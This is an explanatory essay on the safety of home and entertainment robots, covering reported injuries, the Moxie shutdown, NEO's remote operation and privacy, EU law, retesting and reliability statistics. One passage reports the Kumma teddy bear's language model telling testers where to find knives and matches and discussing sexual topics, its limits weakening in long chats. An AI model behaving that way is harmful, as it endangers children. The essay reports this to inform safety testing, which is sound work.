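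The robot's sensors and its ability to stop were meant to protect the boy. They failed if the parents' account is right, but if the company's is, he fell even though they worked, because no robot can avoid every toddler. For the woman's robot, the second possibility is more worrying. She might step back from the kitchen counter into a robot that has correctly stopped behind her, and an unexpected obstacle at shin height can easily make a frail person fall. The designer could prevent some of these falls by having the robot avoid waiting directly behind her.

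Talking toys can also fail through what they say. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a November 2025 report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes the group's tests of Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that spoke through an OpenAI language model. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI cut off the company's access. The bear was back on sale before the end of November.

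Kumma had limits on what it would discuss, but they weakened as conversations went on. A maker who tested only single messages, as Fan and colleagues' benchmark does, could easily have missed this. The woman may chat with her robot for an hour in the evening, so its maker should ask the question about a double dose at the end of a long, friendly conversation as well as at the beginning.

### Which premise failed

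The accidents fall into groups according to which step of the designers' argument failed:

| Case | What was there to prevent the harm | Failed step |
|---|---|---|
| Macao, 2026: a robot startles an elderly woman, who goes to hospital | Probably nothing, since the robot's maker may not have counted fright as a hazard | Unlisted hazard |
| Urumqi, 2026: kick to the stomach | Distance from the audience, with no barrier | Missing constraint |
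| Xiangyang, 2025: kick to the face | The operator's judgement of distance | Weak constraint |
| Hunan, 2026: robot falls on a spectator | Staff at the scene, with no solid barrier | Weak constraint |
| Chengdu, 2026: robot knocks down an elderly person | A preset path, with no barrier as a backup | Constraint did not hold |
| Linyi, 2026: kick to a boy who crossed the tape | Tape, warnings and the operator | Constraint did not hold |
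| Palo Alto, 2016: collision with a toddler | Sensors and automatic stopping | Constraint did not hold, if the parents were right |
| Kumma, 2025: unsafe talk | Limits on the language model's topics | Constraint did not hold |

Some of these labels are debatable. Anyone who thinks tape could never have stopped a child would label the Linyi case a weak constraint. The Macao case is the least certain, because TVB News reports only that the robot startled the woman and that she went to hospital afterwards. It is still relevant to home robots, because a machine that approaches silently in a dark hallway could frighten an 82-year-old woman into falling, and calculations of contact force do not cover that risk.

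The table gives some support to the designers. Almost all the physical hazards in it were obvious, and a solid fence would probably have prevented most of the injuries at the shows. These cases are poor evidence that engineers can't foresee how robots hurt people.

People other than the robot's designers left out the fence. Unitree makes the robot, a rental company or contractor operates it, and a museum or shopping centre provides the floor. A former rental operator told 第一财经 that a quick learner can master the controls in an hour or two and that operators need no licence. Zhou Di, an engineer on an expert panel of China's science ministry, added that operators at many shows choose not to reduce the robot's torque or range of movement, because that would spoil the effect.

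The maker could take that choice away, for example by selling a robot that performs high kicks only after a sensor confirms that the area is clear. But it may have little legal reason to do so. Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed for the same report, said that the manufacturer need not pay compensation unless there is evidence of a defect. Responsibility for the woman's robot is divided in a similar way, with her daughter as the operator. If her daughter can turn off the speed limit because the robot is annoyingly slow, the maker has let someone remove the limit who may not know why it is there.

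### Two safety officers for each robot

The most specific response to the accidents is a trial permit scheme in a Beijing development zone. 新京报's *首个具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地* (2026) reports that the scheme began in August with three companies, seven robots, 14 full-time safety officers and 16 remote cameras. Electronic fences are meant to keep the robots inside the performance area. Companies must register every show, submit its plan and content for review, and share the robot's operating status live, according to 人民日报's *北京经开区创新举措助力机器人表演规范化* (2026).

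These measures directly address several of the failures in the table. An electronic fence might have stopped the Chengdu robot before it reached the crowd, provided the robot's positioning was accurate. It would not have helped the boy in Linyi, who was already on the robot's side of the line. The scheme is still too new and small to show whether permits reduce injuries.

Few of these precautions would work in the woman's flat. A show can keep the robot and the audience apart, but she lives with her robot and needs it to come close enough to hand her a glass. She also can't have two safety officers. If anything, her robot needs stricter limits than a dancing humanoid. Fang Bin, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, suggested to 北京日报 that regulators could grade robots partly by whether they touch people and whether those people are healthy, ill or disabled. On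 that scale, a reminder robot with an arm would rank above most of the robots that have made the news.

### What the records leave out

Nobody can calculate an injury rate from these cases, because nobody has counted the hours that the robots were in use. Yicai cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew tenfold and the number of injuries fivefold, the news would report more accidents even though the number of injuries per show had halved. One rental platform told 北京日报 that it put on nearly 200 shows with almost 1,000 robots in the first week of October. To judge how safe those shows were, an investigator would also need a complete count of the injuries.

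The amount of publicity an accident gets is a poor guide to how serious it was. The kick in Urumqi caused no serious injury, but someone filmed it, and the international press reported it within days. The girl in Xiangyang lost four teeth, but her case attracted wide attention only nine months later. After months of disagreement, the parties settled within days of the coverage. If a family settled quietly in the first week, their case might never appear in any record. The AI Incident Database lists 27 reports about the robot in Palo Alto and five about the one in Urumqi. These figures count news coverage, though a reader could easily mistake them for a measure of harm.

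The databases also repeat mistakes and disputed claims from the news. The entry for Palo Alto is titled "Security Robot Rolls Over Child in Mall", which follows the parents' account rather than the company's. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, attributes the injury in Xiangyang to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The museum blamed an operator for misjudging the distance. The difference matters to designers because better sensors might fix an autonomous robot that fails to respond to children, while protecting people from a careless operator requires a robot that blocks dangerous commands near them. The OECD's text is AI-generated and doesn't mention that the accident happened in 2025.

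The monitor's entry *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (OECD, 2025) has a similar problem. One explanation for the kick is a malfunction or unexpected behaviour, and another is a fault in measuring distance. Such entries are useful for identifying hazards, but not for determining what caused an accident.

Official reporting is better where it exists. In the United States, makers of medical devices, including wearable robots that help people walk, must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. The Food and Drug Administration publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. The agency warns that the reports can't show how often injuries happen, because people don't report every event and the number of devices in use is often unknown. A report also doesn't prove that the device caused the injury. A robot sold as a household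 helper rather than a medical device would fall outside this system, even if it did much the same work.

Near misses are the largest gap in the record. The leaping robot dog in Beijing is on record only because a newspaper was writing about robot safety. A near miss in the woman's flat would be a morning when the robot announced the wrong compartment and she happened to notice. Unless the robot records her correction and sends it to the maker, the maker will learn about the fault only after someone fails to catch the error.

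Harm that develops slowly is even less likely to be recorded. For example, nobody is likely to film a widow as she gradually stops ringing her friends or loses the strength to walk to the kitchen. The lack of such cases in incident databases is therefore weak evidence that companion robots are harmless.

### A flight recorder for robots

The girl's family in Xiangyang repeatedly asked for the robot's running logs, the operator's training records and an investigation report. By late August 2026 they had received none of them, according to 紫牛新闻. A log could have shown, for example, when the operator gave the command to kick and whether anyone tried to stop the robot.

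In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and the relevant internal state of the robot. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, they and their colleagues later described how investigators could combine such data with witness interviews, as they do after air and rail accidents.

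Winfield and colleagues imagined an accident very close to the situation of the woman of 82. An older woman lives at home with an assistive robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she stops moving. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The robot is wandering about aimlessly and hasn't called anyone. Winfield and colleagues planned to stage mock accidents of this kind, with volunteers playing the people involved, so that investigators could try out the method before a real accident.

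Suppose the woman in the invented example has a stroke after missing her blood thinner for a week. The robot's summary shows a "yes" for every morning. A recorder with more detail might contain this for the first day:

| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | Schedule: tablet due |
| 8:00:04 | Robot speaks the reminder |
| 8:00:09 | Microphone picks up "yes" from the direction of the television |
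| 8:00:10 | Camera: woman in her chair, eyes closed |
| 8:00:11 | Robot marks the tablet as taken |

The investigator can now see that the robot accepted an answer from the television while the woman was asleep. The hazard was foreseeable, and the designer had required the robot to wait for her confirmation, but this safeguard failed because the robot never checked who was speaking. Without the third and fourth lines, it would look as if the woman had lied about her medicine or forgotten that she hadn't taken it.

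A robot's recorder also has to keep the right data for long enough. To protect a user's privacy, a maker might overwrite everything after two days, which would usually be enough time to investigate a collision. But if the user has a stroke a week after first missing a tablet, the record of that missed tablet would be gone. A reasonable compromise is to delete sound and images quickly but keep a written log of events for months, stored on the robot rather than on the company's servers. Even then, the log can't show what happened out of the robot's sight, such as whether the user took the tablet later.

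After the robot kick in Urumqi, the Hong Kong legislator Wong Kam-fai asked whether the government would draw on the rules for small drones and require developers of such robots to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. The technology secretary, Sun Dong, promised only to monitor the technology closely and act when necessary, TVB News reported.

Someone independent also has to examine the records. Luo told 第一财经 that after a car crash in China, the traffic police issue a finding that divides responsibility between the parties, but people injured by a robot often have no trusted third party to do this and must go to court. Insurers can't easily take on this role, because they have almost no past claims to work from and manufacturers may not want to share their data. In Palo Alto, Knightscope cited its robot's sensor data in its defence, and the boy's parents had no recording of their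 own to challenge it.

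## Keeping the limits in force after sale

Most of the robots that hurt people at the shows did so because somebody had left out a barrier. A home robot can hurt someone even if its maker set every limit correctly, because a limit that worked at the factory can stop working later. The 82-year-old woman might keep her robot for ten years, and the designers' third premise, that the constraints hold in real use, has to stay true that whole time.

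### How a tested limit lapses

Software updates are probably the most frequent cause. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch statement for its humanoid, promises a machine that "grows in abilities with every software update". But a hazard analysis covers only the abilities the robot had at the time. If an update lets the woman's robot open cupboards, the robot can also reach the drain cleaner. An update can also loosen an old limit. Raising the speed cap from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s would save a few seconds per trip but increase the peak force on her chest from 327 to about 392 N.

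If the robot's language model runs on a supplier's servers, the robot can change even when its maker does nothing. The children's robot Moxie, for example, used OpenAI's technology and shared recordings of children with Google and OpenAI, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*. When a supplier retires a model, the replacement may answer differently. At the rates Fan and colleagues measured, a switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 mini would make the woman's robot mishandle nearly eight times as many risky questions.

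Parts also wear out. 1X rates NEO's tendon drives for 2,000,000 cycles at normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load. At 500 cycles a day, a drive would last about 11 years at normal load and 200 days at triple load. Repairs can also introduce risks. If a technician replaces a 20 mm pad on the woman's robot with a 16 mm one, a bump against her chest exceeds the contact limit again.

Other lapses begin with the people in the flat. The woman's daughter may start sending the robot to the kitchen for soup, a task nobody analysed. The woman's health may also change while the robot stays the same. She may bruise more easily, or miss the reminders because her hearing has got worse.

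A security flaw can let an intruder watch through a robot's camera or send it commands. Limits built into the motors still hold, but software limits hold only if the intruder can't change them.

### The end of Moxie

The maker can also go out of business. In December 2024 the American company Embodied told customers it was closing. It made Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children aged 5 to 10. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that the lead investor in a vital funding round had withdrawn at the last minute. Embodied expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days.

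The robots were not defective. Moxie told jokes, played games and talked with children about their feelings, but it needed a constant connection to AI software on remote servers. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* explains that without Embodied to pay for that software, the robot lost its core functions. According to AppleInsider, Embodied's FAQ ruled out any offline use. Embodied also ended repairs and warranties, and customers on payment plans still had to pay. The company said it could not afford refunds, although Gizmodo reports that it would "try" to refund some recent orders.

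Parents had to tell children who had bonded with Moxie about the closure. The robot had started with "missions" in which it and the child got to know each other. Embodied gave parents a letter from the "Global Robotics Lab", the laboratory in Moxie's backstory, to help them explain the news in a way that suited their child's age. Families filmed their goodbyes, and some of the videos went viral on TikTok.

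Within weeks, Embodied released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot from their own homes. In its letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, the company told them to install a last update and set up the new software before its servers shut down, by 30 January 2025. It had no support staff left, so it sent people with questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video.

The letter did not promise patches or a warranty, even for security, and did not claim that OpenMoxie complied with consumer protection rules. A technically skilled parent could keep the robot talking, but owners had to take full responsibility for running it, and no company remained responsible for what it said to a child.

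The woman couldn't follow a setup guide like that, and she would lose her reminders as well as the robot's company. The maker of her robot should have an offline version ready before the first sale. It could also give an independent trustee the software and enough money to run its servers for a year. Embodied's late release suggests that a local version was feasible all along, though it doesn't show that it worked as well as the original.

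### Who can see through NEO and steer it

1X plans to use remote operation for chores that NEO can't do on its own. The owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter, according to Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*.

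It isn't clear how much customers will depend on these operators. The Jerusalem Post reports that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, conceded that the operators would do most of the work at first. But Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* quotes him as saying that NEO would do most things in the home autonomously once it ships.

Customer deliveries do not seem to have begun. 1X took more than 10,000 orders in the first week but had delivered no robots to consumers by late August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026). Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November, although some employees were already using defective NEO heads to control devices at home. 1X is targeting the end of 2026 for its first private deliveries, according to heise online's *1X to deliver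 humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The company has promised safeguards for remote operation, but they have no record yet in customers' homes.

1X promises that the owner will use an app to choose when an operator may connect and which tasks the operator may do, and that nobody can take control without the owner's approval. The software can blur people in the camera picture. The owner can also set forbidden zones, such as a bedroom or bathroom. The Robot Report says the robot will never enter these zones, but in another account 1X bars it from them only while it is under remote control. That narrower promise would still allow a NEO moving on its own to take its cameras into the bathroom.

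Owners can steer NEO themselves from anywhere, using the app and a headset. If the 82-year-old woman's robot had this feature, her daughter could check whether she had fallen, but could also look around the flat without asking her mother.

A human operator avoids some of the risks of a language model. Most people, for example, would recognise drain cleaner and wouldn't serve it to anyone. But operators can misjudge distances, as the one in Xiangyang apparently did, and they feel very little of what the robot touches. Road to VR compares operating one to pouring red wine with numb hands.

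The connection also adds a delay. Suppose the picture and the command together take 0.3 seconds to travel, and the operator needs 0.7 seconds to react. At 0.5 m/s, the woman's robot covers half a metre before it begins to brake, which is more than the 0.3 m its distance monitor is supposed to keep clear. The monitor therefore has to run on the robot and overrule the operator, just as it overrules the language model. Limits on which objects the robot can handle have to work the same way. Børnich says NEO can't pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy, which would rule out the tea in the woman's lap if the limit also binds the operators.

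Some privacy settings make the operator's job harder. An operator who sees only a blurred figure can't tell whether the user is wincing or reaching for a glass. Keeping the robot out of the bathroom protects the user's dignity, but she may well fall there, and the robot then can't come to her.

Børnich acknowledges that a security breach is always possible. Fortune reported that a man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuum cleaners. An intruder could do more with a robot that has hands. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer interviewed for TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), says a court or the police could also demand private recordings.

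1X's statements about data are hard to reconcile. In its published answers to customers, 1X promises that they can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. But Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 does so "because you’re okay with that social contract", meaning that 1X gets data in return for better help. Opting out later may also be too late for some recordings, since McGee considers it virtually impossible to remove someone's data completely from a model trained on it.

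The owner also can't be sure which company will hold the data. In August 2026, SoftBank was in talks to buy a majority stake in 1X, according to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows personal information to pass to another company in a sale or bankruptcy. The policy covers the website and other dealings with customers but doesn't specifically mention recordings from inside a home, so anyone buying a robot should ask for a written answer about those.

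### When the owner dies

Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is running a study with older people on what should happen to a companion robot and the personal data it carries after its owner dies. "We don’t know the answers," Xie told Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*.

When the woman dies, her robot might hold three years of evening conversations, a record of every pill she took and pictures of her visitors. Her daughter may want to keep the recordings of her mother's voice, but the woman may have told the robot things she never wanted her daughter to hear. The maker may want the recordings for training. The EU's general data protection law doesn't settle the matter, because it protects only living people and leaves rules about the dead to each country.

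When a user dies, a good default would be to seal the robot's event log until the time for legal claims has passed and delete the rest of her data, unless she had chosen otherwise. Deleting everything at once would be simpler, but it could destroy evidence about how she died. The maker should ask what she wants when she first sets up the robot and again every year, because she may not know at the start how much she will tell it.

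### What European law adds

Four EU laws turn some of this upkeep into a duty. They take effect at different times:

| Law | When it applies | Lapses it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Wear, unplanned modifications, tampering, lost connections |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Security flaws and, to a small extent, closure |
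| Product Liability Directive | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Harm from faulty updates, missing updates or suppliers' software |
| AI Act, as amended in 2026 | In stages, with the duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products postponed to 2 August 2028 | New language models and major changes to the AI |

The Machinery Regulation requires the maker to allow for fatigue and ageing and to tell owners how often to inspect the parts that wear. Anyone who modifies a machine in a way its maker didn't plan generally takes on the maker's legal duties if the change adds enough risk to need new protective measures. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions going back five years. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard. Some household appliances fall under other EU rules instead, but a care robot with an arm most likely counts as machinery.

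The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the maker planned, which leaves a gap. A company that sells a robot on the promise of new abilities has planned them, at least loosely. Its original risk assessment should cover those abilities, but nobody can properly assess a skill that engineers will invent three years later.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to fix security flaws for a stated support period, normally at least five years. They must already report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. A maker that can no longer meet its duties because it is closing down must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. Embodied's customers got such a warning, but the act would not have kept their robots talking.

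The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the cause was within its control, such as a bad update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. This would have helped a family like the one in Xiangyang, which asked for the robot's logs for months. The directive also lets injured people claim against an importer when the maker is outside the EU. But compensation comes after the harm, and a bankrupt maker may be unable to pay it.

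The AI Act applies most directly to a supplier's new language model. Since August 2025, it has required companies that supply general-purpose models to give up-to-date technical documentation to the businesses that build on them. A robot's maker can learn of a change from these documents, but not how the new model answers a frail woman's question about a double dose. The Act also requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a substantial modification. It is uncertain how far that rule will apply to robots, because the amendment was also meant to spare machinery makers two overlapping sets of checks.

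None of the four laws requires anyone to notice that the woman's health has changed. The liability directive requires courts to consider the needs of the people a product is meant for, but only after someone has been hurt.

### Which changes need new tests

The maker has to fill that gap itself, and a schedule agreed before the first sale makes it harder to skip a test when an update is late. For the woman's robot it could look like this:

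| Change | Tests to repeat | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Update to driving or the arm | Speed, braking, the distance monitor and contact forces on a dummy | A safety engineer who didn't write the update |
| New or altered language model | Questions on doses, symptoms and distress, including some at the end of long chats | The same engineer and a pharmacist |
| Repair, or a year of wear | Arm force, padding, brakes and the stop button | A trained technician |
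| New task | Hazard analysis of the task and a check for conflicting rules | The maker, at the request of the woman or her daughter |
| Change in her health | Contact limits, whether she hears the reminders and whether she can still stop the robot | A nurse or doctor, with her consent |
| Security fix | A short automatic test of all the limits | The maker's head of security |
| New operators or a new remote system | Delays, forbidden zones and loss of connection during a task | The safety engineer |

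A robot that fails any test keeps its old software, or has the affected ability turned off, until someone fixes the fault. Security fixes need to be released fastest because the robot stays vulnerable while they are being tested. They should be released separately from new features, so that a maker rushing to fix a security flaw doesn't also ship an untested feature, such as a new way of opening cupboards.

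Makers often send an update to a few customers first, but a small trial misses rare faults. If a fault appears in one robot in a thousand each week, a week's trial on 100 robots has only about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a trial on 1,000 robots has about a 63% chance. Gradual release is worth using because it limits how many people a bad update reaches, but it can't replace the tests in the table.

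Changes in the woman's health are the hardest to catch. She may not tell the maker about a new prescription, and she has a right not to. The robot could ask her every three months whether her medicines, hearing or walking have changed, and offer to arrange a visit. Someone with a failing memory may wrongly say no, so the yearly service should include a conversation with her and, if she agrees, with her daughter.

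### Without a network

A factory robot can usually stop when it loses its connection, but if the woman's robot stopped, she would miss her blood thinner. The speed cap, the distance monitor, the rules, the stop command and the medicine schedule therefore have to run on the robot itself. Open-ended conversation and remote operation can wait until the connection returns, as long as the robot tells her plainly that they aren't working.

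If the connection drops while an operator is using the robot to hand a user a glass, the base should stop at once. The arm should hold still long enough for the user to take the glass, then slowly put it down if she hasn't. When the connection comes back, the robot must discard the operator's old commands, because the user may have moved.

A robot's stored medication schedule can go out of date while the network is down. After a day without contact, the robot could add to each reminder that it can't confirm the schedule and that the user should ring the pharmacy if anything has changed. Stopping the reminders would be worse for most users, who would then miss doses they need.

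She also needs a way to get help, so the robot should have a mobile connection that doesn't depend on her home internet. Her daughter's phone could take the place of the staff's control panel in the MIRAS example and raise an alarm if the robot hasn't sent a signal for an hour. The maker can test all of this cheaply by switching off the router for a full day, first in the laboratory and then at every yearly service.

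## How much evidence a safety claim needs

These tests give the maker separate results, such as force readings, proofs about rules, answers to questions about doses, and counts of the errors that users caught. Somebody still has to decide whether the results justify leaving the robot alone with an 82-year-old woman. In nuclear power, railways and defence, engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a widely cited definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment.

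The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Under this approach, regulators set the goals and developers have to show how they meet them. This suits industries that change faster than anyone can write detailed rules, such as home robotics.

### A safety case for the woman's robot

The top claim has to be narrow enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on AI, recommends that it name the system and model versions, the tasks, the surroundings, who has authority over the robot and how much risk is acceptable. For the woman's robot it might read:

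*Hardware version 2 with software version 5.1 has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours when it reminds one woman to take her tablets, fetches light objects and talks with her, in a flat without stairs, while a pharmacist confirms every change to the schedule.*

The pharmacist is part of the claim, so this maker has already given up on engineering alone. Four sub-claims support the top claim:

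| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Body: a bump does not injure her | Motors that can't exceed 0.5 m/s, padding, forces measured on dummies | The contact limits come from healthy adults, and a nudge could still make her fall |
| Actions: the robot does only what the rules permit | Model checking of the rules, proof for the distance monitor, tests with faulty sensors | The proofs assume that the robot recognises people and objects |
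| Speech: it gives no harmful advice | Thousands of test questions, some at the end of long chats | Nobody can list everything she might ask |
| User response: she catches wrong reminders and can stop the robot | A home trial with planted errors | In the invented trial, users caught only 30% |

The last row is the weakest, and it affects the others. If the maker accepted a few wrong doses in the speech tests because it was sure the woman would question them, a 30% catch rate weakens the speech row too. If the dispenser locked every compartment except the current one, safety would depend much less on how she responds to reminders. Speech would then probably be the weakest row.

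For the actions row, designers can set numerical limits as well as check rules. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) starts from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress and turns the results into limits on probabilities and costs. One limit covers the probability that the robot abandons the task after a garment snags, and another covers the expected cost of failures it doesn't detect. An assessor can check limits like these against measurements, which is hard to do with a claim such as "the robot handles snags safely".

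Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the maker is 95% sure of each of the four and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 81% sure that all four are true (0.95⁴).

Habli and colleagues acknowledge criticisms of safety cases, including that they can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise, a danger that an official review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge a lack of robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate. Because a maker could easily fill the last column of the table with reassurances, it should pay somebody outside the company to fill it in.

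### From 99% to one in a million

The top claim sets a much higher standard than the success rates that robot makers usually publish. In the example from Rachman and colleagues, the 99% reliable robot makes 100 mistakes a day, or 12.5 an hour if it works eight hours a day. Most will be harmless, such as a gripper missing a cup and trying again. The robot stays within one dangerous failure per million hours only if no more than one in 12.5 million of its mistakes is dangerous.

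A success rate can also count unsafe runs as successes. The 2026 survey separates safe success from unsafe success, in which the robot completes the task but breaks a safety limit on the way. Most scoring systems would give full marks to a robot that brushed against the woman's walking frame before delivering her glass of water.

The target of one dangerous failure per million hours is an assumption, and not an especially strict one. If the woman's robot runs for eight hours a day, or 29,200 hours in ten years, it has about a 3% chance of a dangerous failure over that period at the target rate. A million such robots would have about 2,900 dangerous failures a year.

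To work out how much testing the target needs, suppose that dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for n hours without one is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give such a clean run only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

An upper bound of one event per million hours requires 3 million hours of operation without an event. One robot running eight hours a day would need more than 1,000 years to reach that total, and 1,000 robots on the same schedule would need 375 days.

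The same rule applies to separate trials. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the exact bounds: 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 with up to 5.8%. A laboratory that films 50 perfect handovers has not ruled out a failure rate of one in 18.

A single failure makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 132 if three fail. For the robots in the fleet test, one dangerous failure would raise the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

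The hours also have to be ones when the robot could bump into someone, which it can't do while it sits on its charger and the woman sleeps next door. If it spends 20 minutes of its eight-hour day near her, the fleet's 3 million hours include 125,000 hours of close contact. The bound for that time is 24 dangerous failures per million hours.

The hours are also not independent of each other. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of robots that practise with little human help, acknowledges that its error ranges are optimistic because they treat every attempt as independent. A thousand robots in similar new flats with good lighting provide less evidence than their total hours suggest, because the same fault may stay hidden in all of them.

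The maker also needs reliable records. Suppose two users fell during the fleet test and nobody can tell whether the robot caused the falls. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends that assessors with uncertain records consider every possible classification of the failures and use the lowest resulting confidence. In this simple calculation, that means counting both falls, which raises the bound from 1 to about 2.1 per million hours.

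### The rates for safety circuits

Makers can point to standard failure rates that seem to avoid all this. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's controls that carry out safety functions, such as the circuit that cuts the power when someone touches a bumper. It grades them by how often they fail dangerously. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a page from a sensor manufacturer, lists the five grades from the 2006 edition, here converted to failures per million hours:

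| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The robot's target lies on the boundary between levels c and d. Engineers can calculate a stop function's failure rate from its parts, so a maker can buy parts for a level d function without running 1,000 robots for a year. If the bumper sensor fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, the logic unit 0.1 times and the power switch 0.2 times, the whole function fails dangerously 0.6 times per million hours, which is level d. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the protection from working when someone needed it, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

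The calculation works for parts that wear out or break at known rates. But if the camera software classifies the woman under a blanket as a pile of laundry, the robot could drive into her feet even though the camera, logic unit and brakes all work. The 0.6 does not include this event because no component has failed, and a better relay would not prevent it.

The standard treats design errors separately. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the newest edition requires a plan for avoiding mistakes in specification, implementation and modification. Designers must also reduce people's motivation to defeat a safety function, such as a speed limit so low that the woman's daughter would turn it off. But the section on software has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A "level d" label on the woman's robot would be evidence that its stop circuit is reliable,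 but it would not cover how the robot decides what to do.

### Why tests can't show very high reliability

Two classic papers from 1993 describe the limits of what anyone can learn by running software and waiting for it to fail. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years.

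Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, extrapolated from an experiment in which each repair made a program more reliable. They estimated that testers of one program would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test should make an observer believe. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

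t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of a million more. Anyone who is confident of the million hours after such a test must have been nearly as confident before it, for reasons unrelated to the test.

Testing brings diminishing returns, as real data from a command and control system show. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, that ratio had risen to 70. Returns diminish because the common faults appear early, leaving rarer ones that take longer and longer to find.

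Despite these arguments, testing could still demonstrate that the robot meets its target. Butler and Finelli's impossibility result concerns rates below one failure per 10 million hours, and the robot's target allows ten times that rate. A wealthy company could run the fleet test. But if society wanted a million home robots to cause only about 30 dangerous failures a year, the target would be one per 100 million hours, and a test with 1,000 robots would take about 103 years to demonstrate it.

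### How to need fewer hours

One reply is that only a small part of the robot has to be that reliable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) emphasise the probability of perfection, meaning the probability that a program contains no faults. Nobody could believe that a language model is free of faults, but it is much easier to believe of a distance monitor that enforces one inequality.

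Suppose the main controller would drive too close to the woman once in 1,000 hours, and engineers are justifiably 99.9% sure that the monitor has no faults. Even if a faulty monitor never prevented these approaches, their expected rate would be 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one per million hours. The maker could estimate the controller's rate from a few thousand hours of driving.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the controller's errors and the monitor's faults are independent and the monitor gets correct readings. If both rely on one camera that can't see a dark dressing gown, both will fail when someone wears one. The remaining 0.1% is also a shared risk, because if the monitor has a fault, every robot sold has it.

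A second language model that checks the first is a weaker safeguard than a simple monitor. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. For example, a vague question about a tablet might well confuse both models.

Prior evidence can also shorten the test. An assessor rarely knows enough to say precisely how likely each possible failure rate is, but may be able to defend some claims about these probabilities. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a method that considers every full set of probabilities consistent with those claims and uses the set that gives the least favourable result.

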